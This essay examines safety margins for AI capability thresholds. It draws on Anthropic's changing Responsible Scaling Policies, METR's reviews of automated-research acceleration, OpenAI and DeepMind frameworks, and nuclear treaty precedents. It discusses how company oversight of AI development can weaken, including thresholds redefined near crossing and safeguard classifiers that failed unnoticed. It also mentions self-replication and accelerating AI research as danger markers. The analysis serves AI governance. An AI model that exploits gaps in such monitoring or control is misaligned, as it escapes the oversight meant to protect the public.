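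The best argument for a wide margin is that a legislature can correct one that is too wide. If better evidence shows that P is far away, it can raise T, and the delay will have lost some months or years of benefits, including lives they would have saved. If the margin is too narrow, there may be nobody in a position to lower T afterwards. Bostrom's plan of hurrying first and pausing late relies on someone recognising the right moment and getting every developer to stop then. With P uncertain by several doublings, that moment could pass before anyone agreed that it had come.

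## Margins that AI companies set and what became of them

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, METR and outside commentators disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold that it had written itself. Company safety policies contain the only margins that anyone has tried in practice on AI, so they are the best evidence of how a margin in a law might hold up. Unlike a ban, these policies let a company carry on building after a model crosses a threshold, provided it adds safeguards such as better protection against theft.

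### A sixfold buffer

Anthropic (2023) set a numerical margin in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, on the second level. A model would reach the third if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised not to train such a model until it had stricter security.

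A model could overshoot the danger threshold because thorough tests take time and it may keep improving during them. Anthropic therefore aimed to have its tests trigger while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous, and to test after every fourfold increase. If the tests trigger at 1 unit of effective compute and the danger starts at 6, a model just below 1 passes. At the next test it is just below 4, so it fails, and its effective compute can still grow by half before it reaches 6. Skipping that test would use up the whole margin, because the next one would come just below 16.

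Anthropic promised to test its models every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. If the tests flagged a model before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause training. It could resume without the safeguards only if it found that the tests had been too cautious, and it first had to write new tests and amend the policy. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

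No company has published a more exact margin than Anthropic's, at least among the main policies. Its weakness was that Anthropic measured the buffer in effective compute, while the danger depended on what a model could do. To set a test at the right level, Anthropic's staff had to know how much less a model could help a bioweapons maker if it had a sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous model, which nobody had yet built.

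### How the rule changed

The second version of Anthropic's policy took effect in October 2024. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) amended it to call for a full assessment when a model's effective compute had increased fourfold, or when six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no way to measure them directly. At METR's latest doubling rate, the time horizon doubles about 1.7 times in six months, compared with 0.8 times in the earlier version's three-month interval.

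Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with a requirement to judge that a model was "sufficiently far" below each threshold. It said the revision reflected a year's experience and was meant to keep safeguards in proportion to the risk without hindering progress unnecessarily. "Sufficiently far" is as vague as "material improvement" in the British draft, but the new version also required the company to treat a model as over a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was below it.

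Under that rule, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make weapons. The margin worked as intended, at least on paper, but a timely warning is much less useful if the safeguard it triggers is flawed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that Anthropic later disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to block such help, which its staff hadn't noticed.

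For automated research, version 2.2 had a separate early marker, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. If a model could not do this, Anthropic could rule out the two thresholds it was most concerned about, automating the work of an entry-level researcher and dramatically accelerating AI progress. On METR's scale, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon in the middle of that range in late 2025. Anthropic concluded about a year later that an acceleration threshold had been met, so the marker was a useful early warning.

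Anthropic rewrote its rules in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026. The new version separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

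The drawback of the change is clearest at the acceleration threshold. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress required, at minimum, security able to stop state-level attackers from stealing its weights. By July, that standard had become a recommendation for the industry in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic itself planned to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, and test its models and safeguards more thoroughly. A company can therefore weaken a margin without changing the threshold, by reducing the safeguards it requires of itself once a model reaches it.

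Anthropic is still committed to delaying development if it has a model past the threshold and is clearly ahead of its competitors. The delay would last until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the commitment lapses if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

### What counts as a doubled pace

In February Anthropic defined the acceleration threshold as the point at which a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Four revisions and less than five months later, the July version gave two ways to meet it. Either AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress had dramatically accelerated. The latter has three conditions:

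- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or more chips.
- If the trend continues, still greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling here means fitting two years of progress into one. If effective compute normally grows by a factor of *k* in a year, it would have to grow by a factor of *k*² for progress to double. Anthropic gives the example of ninefold growth, which would have to become 81-fold. The sixfold buffer of 2023 would have lasted about ten months at the ninefold rate and about five at the 81-fold rate.

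The July wording is stricter than February's in that doubling the fastest sustained stretch is presumably harder than doubling the six-year average, but looser in that Anthropic can now meet the threshold on a forecast alone. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that more detailed definitions have replaced simpler ones, and the detail is welcome for a disputed threshold. But Anthropic was redefining the threshold as it approached it, which made it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company was clarifying its commitment or retreating from it.

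### One set of facts, several verdicts

By February, Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, so its judgment that they could not yet automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the company's report didn't adequately support that conclusion.

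By the next report, on 14 August, the margin was much smaller. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, whose own calculation gave 1.97, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, since nobody can measure the pace of AI research to within 2%.

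The verdicts then came quickly:

| Date (2026) | Who | Verdict on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic, public report | Not yet a factor of 2 |
| 14 August | Anthropic, private report | Probably just under 2, plausibly over |
| Early November | Anthropic, to investors | "May imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR | Plausible that the mid-July models had crossed it |
| 6 November | Cotra | Apparently crossed already |
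| 9 November | Anthropic, on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though that is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic, to investors | Met |

The last entry comes from an amendment to the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company reached this decision by looking at how fast its research was moving overall and what it expected of later models, not at what current models had shown. Zinner points out that this is compatible with the previous day's system card, because the card covers a single model and the prospectus covers where the company expects its research to go.

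Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to read the rule. METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before and that AI caused roughly 80% of the increase. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The July text requires only that the overall pace has doubled and that automation is plausibly a substantial cause. On that reading, which is Cotra's, these figures put Anthropic over the threshold. Those who think AI alone must double the pace will say that the company is still below it.

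The baseline matters as much. METR's comparison period may include an unusually slow stretch for Anthropic, whereas the policy requires comparison with the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, a pace double the baseline would be only 1.67 times the fastest sustained rate. Mowshowitz also traces a rise in published estimates of the speed-up, from at least 1.5 in a September system card to about 1.7 in a later one, and then to METR's 1.9 once unreleased models were included.

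Cotra's reading of the July text seems better, because the words "expect" and "plausible" set a low standard of proof. The baseline is uncertain, but that is a reason to say "we can't tell", and the 2025 policy covered that case. If that policy's burden of proof had applied to this threshold in August, Anthropic's private admission would have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed.

Instead, almost three months passed between the public "not yet" and the determination. The delay probably did little harm, because METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But under a ban, the same delay would use up about 0.8 doublings of the margin at METR's latest doubling rate, slightly more than the worked example in the previous section allowed for the authorities' entire reaction time.

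### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2025 has two thresholds for each kind of danger. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes, and also needs safeguards during development. Reaching High therefore gives some warning of Critical, but OpenAI doesn't say how far apart the two are meant to be. The framework doesn't prohibit models even at the Critical level, so when OpenAI said in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, it had to protect the model but didn't have to abandon it.

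The framework also sets a higher threshold for acceleration than Anthropic's policy, fivefold rather than twofold. One way for a model to reach Critical in self-improvement is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Two companies with the same measured acceleration could therefore report opposite results, each correctly by its own rules. A fivefold pace sustained for months is also a very late warning for anyone who thinks automated research is the point of no return.

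Google DeepMind has come closest to setting a trigger level in the sense of T. Its Frontier Safety Framework lists critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company sets an alert threshold below each level, as a sign that a model might reach that level before the next round of tests. In 2024 it aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It later said it might test more often, or move the alert threshold, if faster progress made its safety buffer too thin.

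In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards, which is the kind of response a margin is meant to allow. The company has the right reason for adjusting the margin, but it doesn't publish a formula for the distance between the two levels, so outsiders can't check whether a revised alert threshold has kept up with progress.

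### Who decided

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can choose directors, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies already impose. The two executives propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

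The Trust can demand an outside review of any risk report. According to Mowshowitz, it didn't demand one for the August report, and he thinks it should next time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) also concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve itself. If so, the people who judge whether research has accelerated dangerously have a business plan that requires it to accelerate.

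That is a conflict of interest, but the record doesn't show simple bad faith. Anthropic let METR examine data that no outside evaluator had seen, and a company determined to hide the crossing could have kept arguing about baselines. But Anthropic did keep control over what the public learned. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that it could have vetoed publication of their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers another part of the August report. Anthropic made no redactions to that review, but it removed so much from the assessment of its research pace that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgment more than they should.

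Version 3.4 requires outside review when a report covers models past the acceleration threshold and is heavily redacted. Under this rule, the company doesn't have to let anyone check its reasoning until it decides that the threshold has been crossed. It would be better to involve outsiders before the crossing, when the verdict is most in doubt.

### What a legislature can take from this

If the threshold were set by law, legislators would write it, a regulator would apply it, and the developer couldn't amend it as its models got closer. But a ban would also give companies more reason to deny that they had reached the threshold. Anthropic could concede in November that it had met its own threshold and go on developing models. A company that faced closure or prison over the same finding would have a strong incentive to argue that 1.97 is below a threshold of 2, and to hire experts who agreed.

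The drafters can settle most of the autumn's disputes in advance by deciding whether the limit applies to a model or to a company's rate of progress, whether a forecast is enough, how much of the acceleration AI has to cause, and which period is the baseline. A forecast can reasonably be enough for a licence, because the regulator is deciding what may happen next, but a criminal conviction should rest on something that has already happened.

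Laws that set a margin also have to allow for revision. Anthropic needed four new versions in under five months, and at least some of the changes improved a poor definition. A parliament can't work at that speed, and a statute with tests from 2023 would be nearly useless by now. Parliament could keep the margin in the statute, let a regulator replace the tests, and provide that no revision may legalise a system that has already failed. The regulator could still make mistakes, but a developer would gain nothing by lobbying for a new test after seeing its results.

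Anthropic made its plainest statement about its threshold in a prospectus, where a company can be liable for misleading investors. Its August report to the public carried no comparable liability for a misleading account of the research pace, and in that report Anthropic chose the more comfortable of two positions. Legislators could make developers similarly liable for what they tell a regulator about their models, including estimates they consider plausible but unproven.

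## Keeping a margin when rivals press against it

A regulator can hold one developer to a trigger level T, but when T binds several rivals, competition pushes each of them toward it. Suppose two AI companies share a market worth 100 a year. They split it evenly if their systems are equally capable, and otherwise the better system takes 70. Both start well below T. Moving up to T gains a company 20 whether or not its rival does the same, so both move. They still split the market evenly, but each now risks being judged over T. To keep them back, the probability of that judgment multiplied by the penalty has to exceed 20.

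Countries have the same incentive, and they also have reason to stay close to the limit because whoever is closest will have the least distance left to go if the agreement collapses. If they are all just below T, an imprecise test will put some of them above it, and rivals who already distrust each other will read those results as cheating, a problem governments have already faced with nuclear weapons.

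### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, banned underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Officials printed the treaty on special paper with a blank for the number, according to a Soviet recollection, *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007). The American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine write in *The Politics of Verification* (1993) that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and that the US side raised this to 150 overnight because the defense secretary insisted. They conclude that the final figure probably won because it interfered least with American weapons programmes.

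The limit took effect only on 31 March 1976, and until then both sides could test above it. The United States tested new warheads at two to seven times the limit and assumed that the Soviet Union was doing much the same. A ban on AI with an announced starting date would encourage a similar rush of training runs before it took effect.

The two governments knew that nobody can predict a bomb's yield exactly. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, they agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, but either side could demand consultations about them. American officials called this the "whoops" clause.

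It covered mistakes by the country testing the bomb, but measurement error by the country monitoring the test was a larger problem. The United States estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves with an uncertainty of a factor of two, so 95% of readings for a true 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. If a country tested at exactly 150 kilotons, half the readings would be above the limit. To reduce that chance to 5%, it would have had to stay below about 84 kilotons, giving up nearly half the yield the treaty allowed.

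Seismic estimates of test size also had a systematic error. The hot rock under the Nevada test site absorbs seismic waves, while the cold, old rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits them well, so a Soviet test looks bigger than an American test of the same size. The US had seen in 1965 how large such an error could be, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

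In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed that seismic readings of Soviet tests needed a correction, but they recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to be sure of not missing a violation. If the rock made Soviet tests look twice as large as they were, half the correction, on the logarithmic scale that seismologists use, would leave a 150-kiloton test reading about 210 kilotons on average. Because the reviewers built their safety margin into the measurement, the margin itself looked like evidence of a Soviet violation.

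### Accusations and inspections

Accusations of Soviet violations soon followed. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as established. President Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union was "likely to have violated" the limit, in a message published by the Reagan Library (1985). The U.S. Government's *NSDD 161*, a classified directive, made the same finding but acknowledged ambiguities in the pattern of Soviet tests and uncertainties in verifying them.

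Critics of the treaty had reason to worry that measurement error could hide a violation of its 150-kiloton limit, but a country could not have counted on that. Defense officials told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300, and that tests of 300 to 450 kilotons would have military value. But a true 300-kiloton test would have had only a 1 in 40 chance of reading 150 or less, and the same chance of reading above 600. Repeated violations would have been even harder to hide. If a country had tested ten times at 200 kilotons, and the errors were random and independent, there would have been a 74% chance that at least one reading exceeded 300. For ten tests at the legal limit, the chance would have been 22%.

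The Soviet Union appeared to be complying with the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the limit. The same methods put about as many American tests over it. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed the charges of Soviet cheating to a failure to account for geology.

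In 1990 the two countries agreed on a new verification protocol for the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974). Each could send inspectors to any test with a planned yield above 35 kilotons. If the planned yield was above 50 kilotons, it could also lower a cable into a nearby hole and measure the shock wave directly. Both thresholds were at most a third of the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. If a country planned no tests above 50 kilotons, the other could still measure two of its biggest tests in each of the first five years, to keep the inspectors in practice.

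The Reagan administration expected the cable method to be accurate to a factor of 1.3. That accuracy would let a country test at up to 120 kilotons, instead of 84, with only a 5% chance of appearing to exceed the limit. When American and Soviet scientists tried the method together in Nevada in 1988, it embarrassed its sponsors by putting an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons. The seismic methods that Washington had dismissed gave 140, according to the Soviet news agency. American officials said the test had been within the limit, and they were probably right.

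Van der Vink and Paine argue that seismic methods could have been as accurate as the cable if each side had set off a few explosions of known yield at its test site. They also argue that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a ban. Both supported further limits on testing, and Paine worked for an advocacy group, but quotations from former officials support their account of the opponents' motive. The protocol took effect on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet test.

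Despite all this, the limit seems to have held for 14 years and roughly 500 tests, without ratification and through some of the worst years of the Cold War. It helped that the limit was a known number, so each side could see what it had to stay under. Cheating also offered only a modest reward, because both sides had tested their large warheads before the deadline and more accurate missiles made such warheads less important. A company or country that secretly exceeded an AI limit might gain far more.

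### Iran and a margin of one year

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six powers, including the United States, was designed around breakout time, which is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the agreement, American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two or three months. They wanted a margin of at least a year so that inspectors could detect an attempt to build a bomb and governments could respond.

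Nobody can inspect a year. The negotiators had to turn it into things that inspectors could count, and the physics of enrichment let them do so. Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, power-station fuel is typically 3 to 5%, and weapons need about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share, and engineers measure their effort in separative work units. The standard formula gives these rough figures for one bomb (about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90%), using 5,060 of Iran's first-generation centrifuges at 0.9 units a year each:

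| Starting material | Uranium needed | Separative work units | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.7% | 8,000 kg | 4,700 | 12 months |
| Enriched to 3.67% | 840 kg | 1,460 | 4 months |
| Enriched to 20% | 150 kg | 290 | 3 weeks |
| Enriched to 60% | 49 kg | 62 | 5 days |

The agreement with Iran capped enrichment at 3.67%, but reaching that level takes more than two-thirds of the work of making weapons-grade uranium. That cap alone would have left Iran about four months from a bomb if it could stockpile enough fuel. The agreement also limited the stockpile to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride (about 203 kilograms of uranium) and the number of centrifuges enriching uranium to 5,060. The permitted stockpile was a quarter of what one bomb required, so Iran would have had to start from natural uranium for the rest. Under all three limits, Iran would have needed ten to twelve months,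 depending on how well the centrifuges ran.

In 2016 Iran twice exceeded its 130-tonne limit on heavy water, by less than one tonne each time, and sent the excess abroad. But the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitored the agreement, repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to its main nuclear commitments. Critics objected that the main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years and breakout time would then shrink without any cheating.

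The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran stayed within the uranium limits for another year and then began to exceed them openly. On 1 July 2019 inspectors measured 205 kilograms of enriched uranium, above the limit of 202.8. Iran reached 20% enrichment in January 2021 and 60% that April. In July 2024 the US secretary of state put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for nine bombs on the figures above. The inspectors then lost track of the material.

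The measurements worked, since a scale could show an excess of 1%, but the political bargain that gave Iran a reason to stay below the limit failed. A one-year margin is useful only if governments can agree on a response within that year, and six years of clear warnings didn't restore the limits. Returning to the old limits would no longer restore the full year, because Iran has learned to build centrifuges that do several times as much work.

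### A threshold known to the last chip

These cases can't show whether a precise limit holds better than a vague one, because each happened only once. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested a similar question on 500 students in Germany, in groups of ten.

Each student could buy up to 10 poker chips for the group at €0.10 each and 10 more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten members. If the group bought too few, everyone lost €15. Some groups knew that they needed exactly 150 chips. Others knew only a range, and a computer drew the number after they had bought their chips. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and made pledges, but neither was binding.

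Suppose the range is 140 to 160. If everyone buys 16 chips, the group is safe, and each member pays €7, gets €8 back and avoids losing €15. But a student who buys one fewer expensive chip saves €0.95, after subtracting her share of its return. Her group's risk rises by 5 percentage points, which costs her only €0.75 on average, so she and everyone else hold back. With a range of 145 to 155, skipping the chip adds 10 percentage points to the risk and costs her €1.50 on average, so she buys it. The incentive to hold back disappears when the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips.

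| Chips needed | Groups certain to be safe | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145–155 condition, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. In the three wider conditions, only one of the 30 groups had any chance, and that chance was 7%.

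Real governments can watch one another and adjust. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, let groups of six contribute money over ten rounds. Nine of ten groups reached a known threshold of $120, but only three of ten contributed that much when the threshold could be anywhere from zero to $240. When a warning halfway through narrowed the range to $108–132, seven of ten did, though with so few groups the improvement could be chance. Only two of the ten groups that received the warning paid the $132 that would have guaranteed safety.

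*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a follow-up by Hurlstone, White and Newell with 750 people in groups of five, found that a known threshold doesn't guarantee success either. When reaching the threshold took half of everyone's money, all the groups succeeded if its location was known, and 80% did if it was uncertain. When it took three-quarters, those figures fell to 64% and 28%. Wide margins may be harder to keep for the same reason, because a lower T means everyone has to give up more.

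### What a sharp number can and can't do

Governments probably wouldn't solve the problem by hiding their uncertainty about the superintelligence threshold S behind one firm number. The students who were given a range could also agree on a target, but they then broke their pledges because nothing happened at the target itself. When the threshold was known, the prospect of losing €15 enforced the agreement. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in such cases "nature herself enforces" the agreement.

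A treaty can supply that punishment. If every country that crosses T loses access to advanced chips, governments know where the penalty begins even though they don't know where S is. Barrett and Dannenberg draw a similar lesson for climate, pointing to the trade restrictions that helped the Montreal Protocol protect the ozone layer. So governments can be honest about the range for S as long as they attach the penalty to one agreed number below that range. The penalty also has to outweigh the gain from crossing T, and the other countries have to be willing to impose it.

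The experiments leave out much of what makes cooperation on AI hard. The players risked only €15, a few dozen dollars or tokens worth a few pounds, and none of them could win by getting ahead of the others. They all accepted that the threshold existed and knew what they would lose by crossing it, whereas governments disagree about whether superintelligence has such a threshold and what would follow from crossing it. The experiments are therefore more useful for showing that vague dangers weaken cooperation than for estimating how often a real treaty would fail.

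AI is also harder to measure than uranium or explosions. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a kilogram of it can't be in two places, whereas a model's weights can be copied. A new tool can also make a model more capable without any material moving. Seismologists can calibrate their instruments with an explosion of known yield, but no one has a model of known dangerousness to calibrate a test with. AI also has no equivalent of the formula for separative work, from which inspectors could calculate how many months remain between T and S.

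Chips are the closest equivalent to centrifuges because inspectors can count them, which is part of the appeal of the computation cap that Scher and colleagues propose. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a declared facility. It describes its numerical limits as guesses and lets the treaty's director-general change some of them immediately when delay would be a security risk, though a change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. That flexibility is necessary while algorithms keep improving, but rivals will contest every change, and companies that set their own thresholds have already moved them often as models got near them.

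Negotiators could still copy the test-ban protocol and start joint inspections at a third of the limit, so that both sides have measured many systems together before a reading matters. They should agree on the tests and corrections in advance, use the best estimate as evidence, and set T lower if they want extra caution. A "whoops" clause that forgives slight breaches would help too, but only if T is far enough below the danger that a model slightly over it is still safe. Under the test ban, the two governments could safely respond to a 160-kiloton explosion with talks alone, because it did no more harm than a legal one.
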